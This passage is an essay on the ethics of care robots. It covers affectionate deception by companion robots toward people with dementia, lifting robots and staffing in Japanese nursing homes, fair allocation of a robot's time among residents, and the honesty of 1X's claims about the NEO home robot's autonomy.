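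Whether "I missed you" passes their test depends on its effects. The greeting has probably done no harm if the woman smiles and goes in to lunch, but it has harmed her if she turns down an outing with her daughter because she thinks the robot would be lonely. The harm may also come later, when the robot breaks or its maker closes. Designers must choose the greeting before they know which of these will happen, and the same sentence will reach thousands of people. They would have to watch how residents respond, and withdraw the line if it regularly kept people from human company.

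### Playing along

People often enjoy illusions they see through. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares speaking machines and computer games with stage magic. The audience at a magic show knows that the magician has not sawn anyone in half, and nobody accuses the magician of lying. A user who answers "I missed you too" with a laugh may be taking part in a similar performance.

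Some evidence suggests that this happens. *Granny and the robots* describes how children who met two robots, Breazeal's Kismet and Cog, still thought of the robots as possible friends after researchers had spent time showing the children the machinery. Some older people wanted to know how a robot worked, while others were content to take it as it presented itself. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* reports that residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro than those with severe symptoms. So people who were more able to recognise a machine seem to have benefited more, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the benefit consists in being fooled. But they may simply have been more able to take part in any activity.

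The comparison with magic works well for a resident who jokes with staff about "that tin man", but not for one who does not know she is watching a show. Dementia also fluctuates and progresses, so the same resident may play along in the morning and believe the robot at night, or enjoy the joke this year and take it literally the next. A designer who relies on residents playing along needs some way to tell when a resident has stopped doing so, and a fixed greeting does not provide one.

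### Lies for the person's own good

Human carers also deceive people with dementia. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots (2023)* discusses "therapeutic lies", which carers tell to relieve stress, avoid aggression or help someone take medicine. For instance, a resident may ask where her mother is, although her mother died decades ago. The carer may answer that her mother will come tomorrow, because the truth would bring fresh grief each time. An article in Technology and Society on deception by robots contrasts Kant's ethics, which rules out lying, with judging acts by their consequences, which may allow a lie that helps in the care of dementia patients. The article still raises the question of whether good intentions are enough to justify building robots that can deceive.

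The comparison with carers supports less robot deception than it first seems to. A carer lies to a particular person, usually because that person is already distressed, and can drop the lie if it makes things worse. Relatives can also ask the carer to explain it. Someone writes a robot's greeting in advance, as a policy for people they have never met. The woman who returns from hospital has not asked a painful question, and "Welcome back" would do no harm, so there is no need that could excuse "I missed you". The case would be different if she were frightened and asked whether anyone had noticed that she was gone. Even then, the robot could fetch a nurse or pass on a true message from someone who had noticed.

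To justify a lie by its effects, a care home would need evidence that the lie works better than an honest alternative. Paro had small effects on mood and agitation over the whole programme, and a switched-off Paro did about as well. No comparable trial has tested affectionate speech in dementia care, so a company that claims its robot's declarations of love are good for residents is mostly guessing.

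### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, argues that critics have lumped together different things.

- *External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. A robot that says "Your daughter rang" when she did not is lying much as a person would.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests an ability or inner state that the robot lacks, such as affection.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals an ability that the robot has. An example is a robot that turns its painted eyes away while a camera in the side of its head goes on recording.

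Danaher considers the hidden kind the most serious and calls it betrayal. A person who mistakenly thinks the robot has stopped watching may undress or talk about her family in front of it, and the designers have then used her trust against her. Someone who wrongly believes that a robot's painted eyes can see will at worst be more careful than necessary.

Danaher is more tolerant of superficial deception because he holds a position known as ethical behaviourism. People cannot observe one another's feelings directly, so they judge whether a friend is fond of them by what the friend does. Danaher proposes judging robots the same way, so that if a robot consistently behaves as a fond companion would, its lack of feeling should not count against it.

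"I missed you" is a superficial deception, which Danaher considers among the least worrying kinds. It would be closer to betrayal if the robot had spent those three days recording visitors to the woman's room, or if the company had written the greeting to make her talk longer and reveal more. The affectionate words would then help to conceal what the robot was doing.

The behaviourist argument is less convincing for a scripted line than for long-standing conduct. When a friend says that she missed someone, the claim fits with other behaviour, such as ringing the hospital or saving a seat at lunch. A robot that stood in the lounge and greeted everyone else as usual did nothing that resembles missing a person, so its claim is false even when judged by outward behaviour alone. Engineers also know how the robot's greeting was produced, and no one understands a friend's inner life that well.

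Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, object that superficial deception can do more damage than Danaher allows. People who overestimate a robot may trust it too much, which can put them at risk. If the woman thinks the robot is fond of her, she may assume it would notice if she fell. Berzuk and colleagues also doubt that a robot's lies about the outside world are just like a person's, since people may assume a machine has looked up the facts and is less likely to be wrong.

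### The British principle of transparency

In 2010, two British research councils convened a group of experts who drafted five principles of robotics. The fourth states that robots are manufactured artefacts, that nobody should design them in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users, and that their machine nature should be transparent. The principles have no legal force, unlike the disclosure rules some governments have since adopted. The group accepted that robot toys can give comfort and did not want to ban every appearance of feeling or intelligence, but it wanted anyone who owns or meets a robot to be able to find out what it really is. It mainly feared that a manufacturer would get money from an attached owner by claiming that the robot had needs or desires, much as Tomy did with its doll Yumel.

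The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who helped draft the principles, defends this one as a matter of responsibility. People decide what a robot is for and what it will seem to want, so they are responsible for it, and the robot is not. Someone who takes the robot for a kind of person may blame it for its makers' actions, as some of the students who met Robovie did. She may also give it time, money and affection that she would otherwise have given to people. So Bryson thinks designers should not build machines that seem to be owed anything. "I missed you" suggests such a debt, because being missed gives a person a reason to come back sooner.

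One objection is that transparency may not change how people respond. The children who saw inside Kismet and Cog still treated them as potential friends. This suggests that transparency doesn't prevent attachment, but the principle is met if people can find out the truth when they want to act on it.

A resident with dementia who forgets every explanation has no practical way to find out what her companion robot is. Staff who keep telling her that it is a machine may hurt her each time, as a carer might by repeatedly telling her that her mother has died. The robot's design therefore has to make clear what it is without relying on her memory. Sullins's call for plainly synthetic emotion helps, because she can see a cartoonish face at every meeting. Even if she takes the cartoon for real, her relatives and carers can check the robot's behaviour for her, provided that the maker tells them what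 it does.

The word "exploit" is also open to interpretation. A company could argue that a comforting lie benefits the resident and exploits nobody. Whether the lie is exploitative ought to depend on what the company gains from it. If a greeting gets residents to use the robot for more hours, and so raises the price a care home will pay, it is hard to defend as pure kindness.

### Why the facts are not enough

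Suppose the woman does not have dementia, the home has told her clearly that the robot has no feelings, and she signs a form before joining in. Berzuk and colleagues, a Canadian team of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that this may still not be informed consent.

In medicine and research, informed consent requires that a person receive the relevant information, understand it and make her own decision. Berzuk and colleagues think that social robots threaten all three conditions. People keep responding to social cues even when they know that a machine is producing them. A woman may know that the robot can't miss her and still feel guilty about leaving it alone, and that guilt may determine what she does.

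The team cites several experiments. In one, a robot told people to continue with a tedious task. Almost half obeyed when it urged them on, even though they knew they could stop at any time. Some did so because they assumed a machine could not understand an objection. In another, passers-by helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it used a script that fitted their cultural background. In other studies, people poured orange juice over a plant when a robot told them to, or followed a robot the wrong way during an evacuation.

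These results show that a robot can influence people who know it is a robot, but they do not quite show that informing people is useless. The participants in the tedious task knew they had the right to stop, but nobody had explained how the robot might pressure them, and such a warning might have helped. People also obey human experimenters. Films move audiences who know that the characters are invented, and no one thinks this invalidates their choice to buy a ticket. But a film character doesn't ask a viewer to stay. Berzuk and colleagues' argument is strongest where a robot uses social cues to affect a decision about the robot itself.

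They draw a useful parallel with bars. Under Canadian law, a bar owes its customers some protection because it profits from selling drinks that weaken their judgement. A company that profits from a robot's charm is in a similar position, and a signed form would not remove its duty.

They derive two design goals from this analysis. The first, congruence, largely restates the duty to match a robot's apparent abilities to its real ones. Some gap is inevitable in a social robot, so designers should keep it out of matters that affect the decision to use the robot. Falsely believing that the robot likes music is less serious than falsely believing that it keeps secrets. The second goal is to preserve the user's autonomy, here meaning her ability to make her own decisions about the robot. Designers should look for how the robot influences people, and above all avoid influencing whether they interact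 with it in the first place.

By these standards, "I missed you" is a poor greeting because it widens the gap between the robot's apparent and real abilities. "I'll miss you", said as the woman gets up to leave, would be worse, because it makes leaving feel unkind while she is still deciding whether to go. A designer who keeps some affectionate language should at least remove it from departures, refusals and requests to switch the robot off.

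### Consent and autonomy when memory fails

People with advanced dementia usually cannot give informed consent to a robot, but they can still accept or reject it. In the Queensland trial, a relative signed for residents who lacked the capacity to consent, and the assistants still asked each resident to agree aloud at every session. Care homes could do the same, and a member of staff should ask before bringing the robot into the room. If the robot asks for itself, with a gesture such as tilting its head, it influences the answer that is meant to protect the resident.

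A system that deceives a person with dementia can leave them much more autonomy than a strictly honest one. *Granny and the robots* praises a smart home without any robot, which its developers built for one man with dementia after consulting his daughter and care workers. When he went near the front door at night, a recording of his daughter's voice encouraged him to go back to bed. He may well have thought she was there, so the system probably deceived him about the outside world. But he could ignore the voice and leave, and the system would then alert staff. He could also override the controls that turned off the taps and cooker. The system improved his sleep and left him more freedom than a locked door would have.

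The example suggests that a false cue is easier to accept when it serves a serious need, is chosen by people who know the person, and leaves her free to do otherwise. The recorded voice met these conditions reasonably well, but a greeting that a manufacturer installs in every unit does not.

Sparrow and Sparrow propose a deliberative poll as another way to respect people's wishes. A representative group of older people would question roboticists and critics at length, then choose between robots and realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from human carers. The best time to ask people with dementia would be early in the illness, while they can still say what they would want later. One woman may write that she would rather have a comforting fiction than be lonely, and another that nobody should ever let a machine tell her it loves her. Carers could follow either instruction, but would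 have to reconsider if the first woman became anxious about leaving the robot, or the second began to ask it for affection.

Without such an instruction, the robot should say "Welcome back". If the woman asks whether it missed her, it can tell her that robots don't miss people and, if true, that her neighbour at lunch asked where she was. This loses some warmth for residents who would have enjoyed the pretence, and nobody has measured how much. But if one resident chooses the pretence, others in the lounge who have not chosen it will hear it too, including someone who was away just as long and whom the robot did not claim to miss.

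## Lifting robots in nursing homes: care values and collective needs

A robot that lifts people out of bed can help only one of them at a time, unlike a robot that greets a whole lounge. Lifting is among the hardest parts of a carer's job. The Engineer's *‘Robot nurse’ can lift patients from ward bed to a wheelchair* reports that care staff in Japan lift a patient from a futon on the floor into a wheelchair 40 times a day on average. Engineers have built machines that do the lifting themselves and others that make the carer stronger.

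### A robot that lifts and a robot the carer wears

In *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, the philosopher van Wynsberghe compares two lifting robots of different types. RI-MAN, from Japan's Riken institute, lifts a patient autonomously. HAL, from Cyberdyne, is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that the carer wears to take part of the load.

The comparison uses four "moral elements" of care from the political theorist Joan Tronto. Attentiveness means noticing what someone needs, responsibility means taking on the task of meeting that need, and competence means meeting it well. Reciprocity means the person receiving care can respond and so guide the carer. The table adds the mechanical hoist, which many homes already have.

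| Element | Hoist with a remote control | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Divided between the resident and the remote control | Left to the robot | Shared by carer and resident |
| Responsibility | Shared by carer and hoist | Left to the robot | Shared by carer and robot |
| Competence | Correct angle and speed, but no social skill | Left to the robot | Shared by carer and robot |
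| Reciprocity | The carer can judge when the lift is over, but the hoist senses nothing | Left to the robot | Shared by carer and resident |

Van Wynsberghe concludes that HAL is ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, and that RI-MAN might suit a private home. The main reason is trust. A resident being lifted depends on the carer for her safety, and if the lift goes well, she has reason to trust the carer. She may later need that trust to be honest about her symptoms or to accept her medicine. If RI-MAN lifts her, she learns to trust RI-MAN, and van Wynsberghe doubts that this trust would carry over to the staff.

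Van Wynsberghe offers no measurements to support this causal claim. It is plausible for a resident who has just moved in, but less so for one who has known the same carer for years. Responsibility is a bigger problem for RI-MAN. Since a robot cannot be held responsible for a lift, the home would have to name a person who is.

Lifting robots need to be compared with hoists as well as with human hands. A hoist raises the resident high above the carer, who is watching the remote control, so the two do not touch and can hardly make eye contact. A carer wearing HAL could restore that contact. Lifting devices may also work autonomously less often in practice than in demonstrations. Bischof, Graf and colleagues (2020) observed their use in care homes and found that carers always had to guide and ease the process.

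Some machines may even improve contact between carers and residents. Half of the Resyone bed detaches to become a wheelchair, so nobody has to hoist the resident. Researchers tracked where people looked during transfers with it, and *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* reports better communication. This case study covers a single nursing home, but it shows that a machine's effect on attentiveness depends on where the carer has to look while using it.

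One nurse in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* said that, as a patient, she would not want a robot to touch her. In *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, people rated how comfortable they would feel in various care scenarios, giving robots 3.71 on average and human carers 4.39. The difference between intimate care (3.65) and other care (4.45) was slightly larger, so part of the discomfort comes from needing such help at all. People who depended on care objected less to robots, so healthy designers and nurses may overestimate how much residents would mind being cared for by them.

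### Design requirements

Van Wynsberghe developed the comparison into a method called care-centred value sensitive design. Tronto's four elements supply the moral content that Landuyt finds missing from ordinary value sensitive design. *Service robots, care ethics, and design* (van Wynsberghe, 2016) describes the steps. The team first watches how people do a task without the robot and records who does what, including what they do badly. It then describes the robot, works out how the same task would go with the robot present, compares the two versions of the task and recommends changes. A team that starts early can still decide how autonomous the robot should be, while one that starts late in development can make only small adjustments.

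The method applies only where someone responds to another person's needs and that person can respond in turn, so it doesn't apply to a robot that mops an empty corridor.

*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) discusses a proposed robot for collecting urine samples on a children's cancer ward. The samples contain toxins from chemotherapy that can pass through the skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. The robot travels to the room and waits for a nurse to confirm that they are present. It takes the sample from the toilet, not from the child's body, and brings it to the nurse, who decides whether to send it to the laboratory. The robot does the dangerous step, but the nurse still sees the child and remains responsible for the result.

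Lifting is harder to divide between robot and carer because, while lifting a resident, the carer also checks how she is moving, meets her eyes and talks to her. A lifting robot has to leave room for this contact. The carer should be able to operate it without looking at a screen, and from a position where the resident can see the carer's face. The carer should start each lift, and the resident should be able to stop it with a word or a gesture. A suit like HAL meets most of these requirements by its construction, but an autonomous robot could do so too if its makers designed it for a carer to stand beside it.

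Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe add that not every resident wants human contact during a lift. One resident may value the company, while another may only want to get to the toilet and prefer a machine that doesn't chat. They consider both views legitimate and would usually let the resident choose, although they accept that a nursing home cannot meet every preference.

The method has had little testing. *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, a paper from 2024, reported that no empirical study was known to have followed it. Landuyt has since adapted it for a care robot company, where engineers said that the resulting tools helped them organise what they already partly knew. This feedback is encouraging, but it does not include the views of anyone a robot has lifted.

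### Autonomy and vulnerability

Care ethicists distrust general principles because good care depends on the particular person and moment. In *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) argue that it is difficult to build robots on that basis, because a human carer without a rule can fall back on sympathy, but a robot has none. They therefore propose giving robots two principles that guide behaviour without dictating it.

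Autonomy here means acting in ways that others could accept, with care for their ability to run their own lives, rather than doing whatever one likes. Vulnerability means that everyone depends on other people, including those who seem self-sufficient. The two principles have equal rank, and neither may override the other, even in an extreme conflict. The robot would also adjust its behavior in response to people's approval and disapproval, somewhat as a child does.

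Giving equal rank to a resident's wishes and her safety works well in mild cases. If she wants to stand up alone and might fall, a robot can let her try while keeping its arms close enough to catch her. The approach helps less when she is developing a pressure sore and refuses to let anyone turn her in bed. Respecting her refusal leaves her injured, but turning her anyway ignores her wishes. A person has to decide what to do, because neither principle outranks the other.

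Learning from approval could also go wrong in a busy home. Carers who are behind schedule will approve of fast lifts, while a resident with dementia may show her discomfort in ways that a robot misses. Over time, the robot would learn to lift the way the staff prefer. To guard against this, developers would have to give the resident's signs of distress more weight than the carer's approval.

Pirni and colleagues also ask whose interests a care robot should serve. They imagine a fire in the home of a patient who has guests, and ask whether the robot should save its owner first or give everyone equal priority. Morally, they lean towards equal priority, but they note that people may be reluctant to buy a robot that does not put them first. They describe several ways to balance these interests but do not choose one.

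### Whom the robot is for

In every shift, a nursing home has to weigh the needs of different people. The resident wants a comfortable lift, and the carer wants a healthy back. The family wants to know that someone is looking after the resident, the home has to staff its rota, and the public insurer wants value for money. Collective needs are the needs of all these parties together, not only those of the robot's owner or the person it is lifting.

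In Japan, residents may have little influence over whether their nursing home uses robots. In 2015 the government set targets of raising the share of people who want to use robots when providing care from 60% to 80%, and of reducing carers' risk of back pain. Prefectures then began to subsidise nursing homes' purchases of robots. The state fixes the prices of care, so homes compete on location and quality. But homes for long-term residents are about 97% full, so a resident who dislikes the robots can't easily move to a home without them.

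### Wright's seven months in a care home

For the book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, the anthropologist James Wright studied how care robots are developed and used. In Danely's *Relatives and Robots*, Wright describes spending three months with engineers on a large national care robot project and then seven months in a care home, which the book calls Sakura. The home tried a lifting robot called Hug, the robotic seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper.

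The carers perhaps rejected Hug, the lifting robot, more firmly than the other two, though it should have been the most welcome because over 80% of them had back pain. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that using the robot meant moving residents "like a piece of luggage". Lifting by hand at Sakura involved touch and joking, which gave carers and residents *anshin*, or peace of mind.

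The robots also made work, because somebody had to move, clean, update and store them. Wright found that these chores took carers away from talking with residents, which is the more skilled part of the job. He blames what he calls "algorithmic care", an engineer's view that treats looking after someone as a series of separate physical and verbal steps. The engineers he met had little contact with the people who would use their machines.

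The carers did not object to technology as such. They kept their records on iPads, and the home eventually bought robot vacuum cleaners because nobody wanted to do the floors. In Breazeal's terms, Sakura accepted a robot as an appliance but not as a friend. However, it also rejected Hug, which was not much like a friend, so a human-like manner cannot have been the only problem. The vacuum cleaners took over a job that the carers did not regard as part of caring.

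Wright's evidence comes from one home, and it is stronger on carers than on residents. A carer may find it disrespectful to lift a resident by machine, while the resident would prefer the machine to a tired carer with a bad back. Carers' health matters too. If a home avoids robots out of respect for residents and its carers leave because of injuries, future residents will have fewer people to care for them.

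### Robots and staffing in 857 homes

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, analysed responses from 857 Japanese nursing homes to a 2017 national survey. About 26% of the homes had adopted at least one robot. Monitoring robots, which warn staff when someone leaves the bed or falls, were in 14.9% of homes. Transfer aids for lifting were in 7.7%, and wearable ones were more common than non-wearable ones. Only 2.8% had communication robots.

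Comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a severe staff shortage may both push a home to buy robots and keep its staff numbers low. The team therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects staffing only by changing how likely a home is to adopt robots. They chose the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home. They first used these plans to predict which homes would adopt robots, then related staffing to predicted adoption, so that the estimate used only the variation in adoption due to subsidies.

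This works only if prefectures with generous robot subsidies did not differ from the rest in other ways that affect staffing. The team found no noticeable difference in labour markets between prefectures with and without subsidies, and adjusted for other grants that helped homes recruit. These checks make the assumption reasonable but cannot prove it.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting a robot |
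|---|---|
| Care workers | 28% more |
| Nurses | 39% more |
| All staff | 26% more |
| Care workers on non-regular contracts | About double |
| Nurses on non-regular contracts | 78% more |
| Regular staff | No significant change |
| Manager says that keeping staff is a problem | Less likely |
| Growth in revenue | No significant change |

The whole increase was among non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts with fewer benefits. The survey did not record hours, so doubling the number of part-timers would not necessarily double the amount of care. The size of the effect is also hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. An average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase would mean about 12 extra people because of machines that were each subsidized by at most about $1,000. The simple comparison gave differences of 3% to 8%.

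Carers may not have benefited in every way. An earlier version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, also found that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses, which the team took as a sign of lighter work. A nurse might prefer the heavier workload and higher pay. The summaries of both 2026 versions, including the one Eggleston and colleagues published in a journal in August, omit this finding.

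In a separate 2020 survey, the team asked more than 700 managers about the robots. Of these, 85.7% agreed that wearable lifting robots reduced carers' physical burden, and 87.6% said the same of the non-wearable type. The difference van Wynsberghe sees between such machines does not show up in these figures, which cover physical burden rather than trust.

The 2026 paper concludes only that robots might not harm the quality of care, and it calls for more research. The title of the university's summary, APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, leaves out that uncertainty. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), which followed homes over time, provides better evidence on quality. It again found more staff and better retention in homes that adopted robots. It also found that these homes restrained residents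 less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, and that their care workers shifted effort to "human touch" tasks.

### Why the two accounts differ

At Sakura, the robots took carers away from residents, and the home stopped using the robots. In the economists' data, homes with robots found it easier to keep staff, who had more time for residents. These findings conflict partly because the studies covered different robots. Wright observed a lifting robot and two communication robots, types that few homes in the survey had. Most adopters had monitoring robots, the type for which Lee and colleagues found the strongest link with employment. A sensor that warns of a fall does not stop carers from handling residents directly, and it may save a round of checks at night.

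The studies also measured different things. The economists classed each home as an adopter or a non-adopter, so a home that rarely used its lifting robot counted the same as one that used it daily. Managers judged whether keeping staff was a problem, while Wright observed what the carers did. Some of the extra staff might have been there to look after the robots, which would fit Wright's account but would not explain why staff became easier to keep.

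Researchers still disagree about whether robots free carers for human contact. Lee and colleagues have evidence from many more homes, but Wright could see tasks that no questionnaire had listed. The answer probably varies by robot, so a company should test its own before advertising that it saves time. It should observe carers for full shifts with and without the robot, and count the minutes they spend charging, cleaning and fetching it.

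*Robots vs migrants?* (Wright, 2019) rejects the common assumption that Japan must choose between care robots and migrant carers. Eggleston and colleagues' data do not support that assumption either. Homes with robots were more likely to have hired immigrants, although the robots do not seem to have been the cause.

### The same robot on different wards

The same model of robot can suit one group and burden another. In *Robots in Organizations*, Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi (2008) studied an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital. Staff on the postpartum units, which care for mothers after birth, fitted it into their work and social life. Staff on the medical units resented it and felt that it took more effort than it saved. Their patients needed a different kind of care, which left the staff less able to tolerate interruptions, and the robot kept getting stuck in busy, cluttered corridors.

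The manufacturer had delivered the same design to both, so the difference lay in the realised value. An average satisfaction score for the whole hospital would have hidden it. Mutlu and Forlizzi's result also shows that the people a robot burdens may not be the ones who benefit from it. For example, a nurse may have to stop and clear the robot's path so that a delivery can reach someone else.

People often help robots in small ways like this. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* describes a remotely operated robot that researchers brought to a Finnish neurology ward. The people with it held doors, called the lift and moved rugs out of its way, and a member of the team sewed mitts for its hands. The patients seem to have been amused, and one told the robot that its white gown suited it. Such help is harmless on a short research visit, but if a ward keeps the robot for years, someone has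 to do this work in every shift, and it should count as part of the robot's price.

### How to divide 480 minutes

In this invented example, a nursing home has one lifting robot, which works for 480 minutes in a shift. Four residents each need nine lifts. A lift takes 30 minutes for Mrs Abe, who is heavy and in pain, 20 minutes for Mr Baba, and 15 minutes each for Mrs Chiba and Mr Doi. All 36 lifts would take 720 minutes, so carers have to do some by hand.

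The robot could give each resident the same amount of time. It could divide its time in proportion to need, which here means meeting two-thirds of each resident's need. Or it could aim for the greatest total benefit, which the home might measure by the number of lifts.

| Resident | Minutes per lift | Equal time | By need | Most lifts in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Abe | 30 | 4 lifts | 6 lifts | 1 lift |
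| Mr Baba | 20 | 6 lifts | 6 lifts | 9 lifts |
| Mrs Chiba | 15 | 8 lifts | 6 lifts | 9 lifts |
| Mr Doi | 15 | 8 lifts | 6 lifts | 9 lifts |
| Total | | 26 lifts | 24 lifts | 28 lifts |

Dividing the robot's time to complete the most lifts means it does only one of Mrs Abe's nine, because hers are slow. Carers must do the other eight by hand, and her lifts are the ones most likely to injure them. A robot designed to complete as many lifts as possible would look efficient but fail the people with the strongest claim to its help.

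The home could correct for this by counting each of Mrs Abe's lifts as three of anyone else's. It would then get the highest total by giving her all nine, which take 270 minutes, and spending the other 210 minutes on 14 lifts for Mrs Chiba and Mr Doi, but Mr Baba would now get none. Maximising a total often leaves somebody out, and who that is depends on what the home counts.

A minimum share avoids the worst of this. If the robot must give every resident at least three lifts and then do as many as it can, it can do 27 lifts, one fewer than the maximum. Houston Claure and colleagues (2020) tested a similar rule in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*. Their algorithm divided resources among teammates of different skill and guaranteed each a minimum. They varied how strict the guarantee was and found that fairness in the distribution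 significantly affected how much users trusted the system. Those users were working on a joint task, where favouring the more skilled person can help the team. The case for a minimum is stronger in a nursing home, because no resident should receive less for being slow to lift, but the experiment cannot show how high to set it.

### What developers owe to the group

The argument for a duty to the group starts from the robot's limited time. While it is helping Mr Doi, it can't help Mrs Abe. The developer influences who goes without help by deciding how requests are queued, which ones take priority, and how the robot's success is measured. If the specification leaves these decisions out, the robot will still favour some residents over others. For example, a robot that answers calls in the order they arrive favours residents who can reach the call button.

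The people affected did not choose these rules and in most cases do not know them. The home buys the robot, and its interest in a full rota may differ from Mrs Abe's interest in a painless lift. Anyone who knowingly shapes how people share something they need should be able to justify the result to each of them, including the person served worst. So the developer has a duty to everyone the robot serves, and to the carers whose backs and working hours depend on it.

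The staffing studies show that a robot affects far more than the person it is lifting, so it is hard to defend limiting designers' duties to that person. Care ethics also supports a broader duty. Tronto's later work adds a further phase of care, "caring with", in which citizens share the work and can rely on one another.

### When the group's benefit meets a refusal

Suppose Mrs Chiba says she does not want a machine to touch her. If developers owe something to the group, the home might reply that her refusal burdens everyone else, because a carer must now lift her by hand nine times. By that reasoning, the group's needs could override anyone's refusal, and the frailest people would be least able to resist.

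The numbers in the example do not support the home's reply. Her refusal frees 90 minutes of the robot's time, enough for it to do the rest of Mrs Abe's lifts. Carers would do 15 lifts by hand instead of 12, but none of Mrs Abe's, and they might well prefer that. In another home, a refusal would be a real burden, so each home should work out the burden rather than assume it.

Even a large burden on others would not justify lifting Mrs Chiba by robot against her will. The group's needs can properly determine how the robot's time is shared among the residents who accept it, but not what may be done to someone's body. Similarly, a shortage of doctors does not entitle a hospital to treat a patient who refuses. In return, Mrs Chiba cannot insist on a carer of her choice whenever she wants one, and may have to wait her turn for a manual lift.

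Her right is worth little if the only alternative is to stay in bed. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe warn that once institutions have introduced robots on a large scale, economic pressure may lead them to use the machines regardless of what residents prefer. They conclude that society must keep human help available for those who want it. Japanese law gives some protection by requiring at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. But homes for long-term residents have one for every 1.2 on average, so they could cut more than half of these staff without breaking the rule.

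### Is distribution the designer's business?

An engineer might object that a robotics company shouldn't decide any of this, because it has no mandate to rank the needs of people it has never met, while the home's staff know Mrs Abe. Evidence from Mutlu and Forlizzi's wards and Landuyt's care settings supports this objection. The same behaviour suited people in one place and not in another, so a fixed rule in the software would be wrong somewhere.

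Others argue that the most important causes lie outside design. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* criticises van Wynsberghe's method for neglecting carers' emotional work and employment conditions, which a better robot can't fix. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for good care* likewise separates responsibility for individual care relationships from the responsibility of institutions and society. If carers earn little more than the minimum wage, as they did in Japan in 2017, a well-designed suit alone will not persuade them to stay.

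These objections are right about who should make the final decision. The home should set the rule for sharing the robot, with residents, families and staff involved, and the public payer should fund enough carers to make refusal possible. But the home can choose only among rules the robot's design allows, and it can't judge a rule without seeing the results. If the software reports only the total number of lifts, the manager will be pleased with 28 and won't learn that Mrs Abe got only one of them.

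The developer should therefore make the choice possible and its effects visible. The robot should let staff change the order of the queue and guarantee each resident a minimum. It should record who waited and for how long. It should not treat a refusal as an error or ask again every few minutes. The company should also be careful about what it promises buyers. If it sells the robot as a replacement for two carers on each shift, and the home dismisses those carers, there may be nobody left to lift Mrs Chiba.

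## The 1X NEO: privacy, remote operators and honest claims

A nursing home can try a robot for several full shifts before deciding whether to keep it, but a household that orders one online has to rely mostly on the maker's description. The best-known robot offered this way is the NEO from 1X Technologies, a company that began in Norway and now builds its robots in California. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced it in October 2025 at a price of $20,000, or $499 a month for a subscription with later delivery. Bernt Børnich is the company's founder and chief executive.

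The NEO is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. Its motors move the limbs by pulling on tendons. A soft plastic lattice and a washable knitted suit cover its body. In *Inside the company building America's first mail-order servant robot*, Eberhardt quotes a designer who wants the robot to feel "more like a couch than a refrigerator". The NEO also chats, tells jokes and remembers earlier conversations, so 1X is offering both a housekeeper and a companion.

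According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers pre-ordered 10,000 robots in five days, as many as the company planned to build in a year. A pre-order commits them to little, since the deposit is $200 and refundable at first. In April 2026 the company promised robots to some customers that year and to others later, and it was sending the first robots from the factory to its own employees to test at home. On 3 November, Koetsier still called the NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026). No public count of customer deliveries had appeared by then, and the company may not have made any. Public information about the NEO therefore comes from press tests, demonstrations and the company's own statements.

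### What the NEO does by itself

On its product page, *NEO*, 1X promises that the robot "works autonomously by default". For a chore the robot doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to "guide" it. The company also calls the first robots' autonomy "basic" and "foundational" on the same page. At launch, Jang and colleagues said that from the first day the robot would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night.

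Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried a NEO in October 2025. It put forks in a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded Stern's sweater and fetched water from the fridge. A 1X employee in a virtual reality headset controlled the robot throughout, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). When the hosts of *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, saw the robot, it failed to pick up an object from the floor and lost its balance, and a person again had to finish the tasks.

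Those tests are about a year old, and 1X has since given the robot more capable hands with a sense of touch. Still, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged in July that it lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, set a useful standard for claims of autonomy, which is whether a humanoid can do a whole load of laundry, from emptying the pockets to putting the clothes away. Crowe had never seen one do this, and most demonstrations show only one polished part of the job.

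1X has not hidden its use of operators, and Børnich told Stern that they would do much of the early work. "Autonomous by default" may be literally true of a robot that opens doors alone and needs a person for anything harder, but people pay $20,000 for a robot to do chores. The word "guide" suggests that the operator only watches and advises, when the operator may be moving the robot's arms. Fortune (2025) says more plainly that "a remote operator will execute the chores". It also calculates that a weekly housekeeper at $220 a visit would cost $20,000 in under two years, which makes the robot look like a good deal, but the comparison holds only if the robot can do a housekeeper's work.

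1X has a duty to describe the NEO so that buyers can predict what the robot will do itself and what a remote operator will do. It could publish a list of chores and how often the robot finishes each one without help in a home that is new to it. A human shape already leads people to expect too much, so vague claims about autonomy do more harm for the NEO than they would for a vacuum cleaner.

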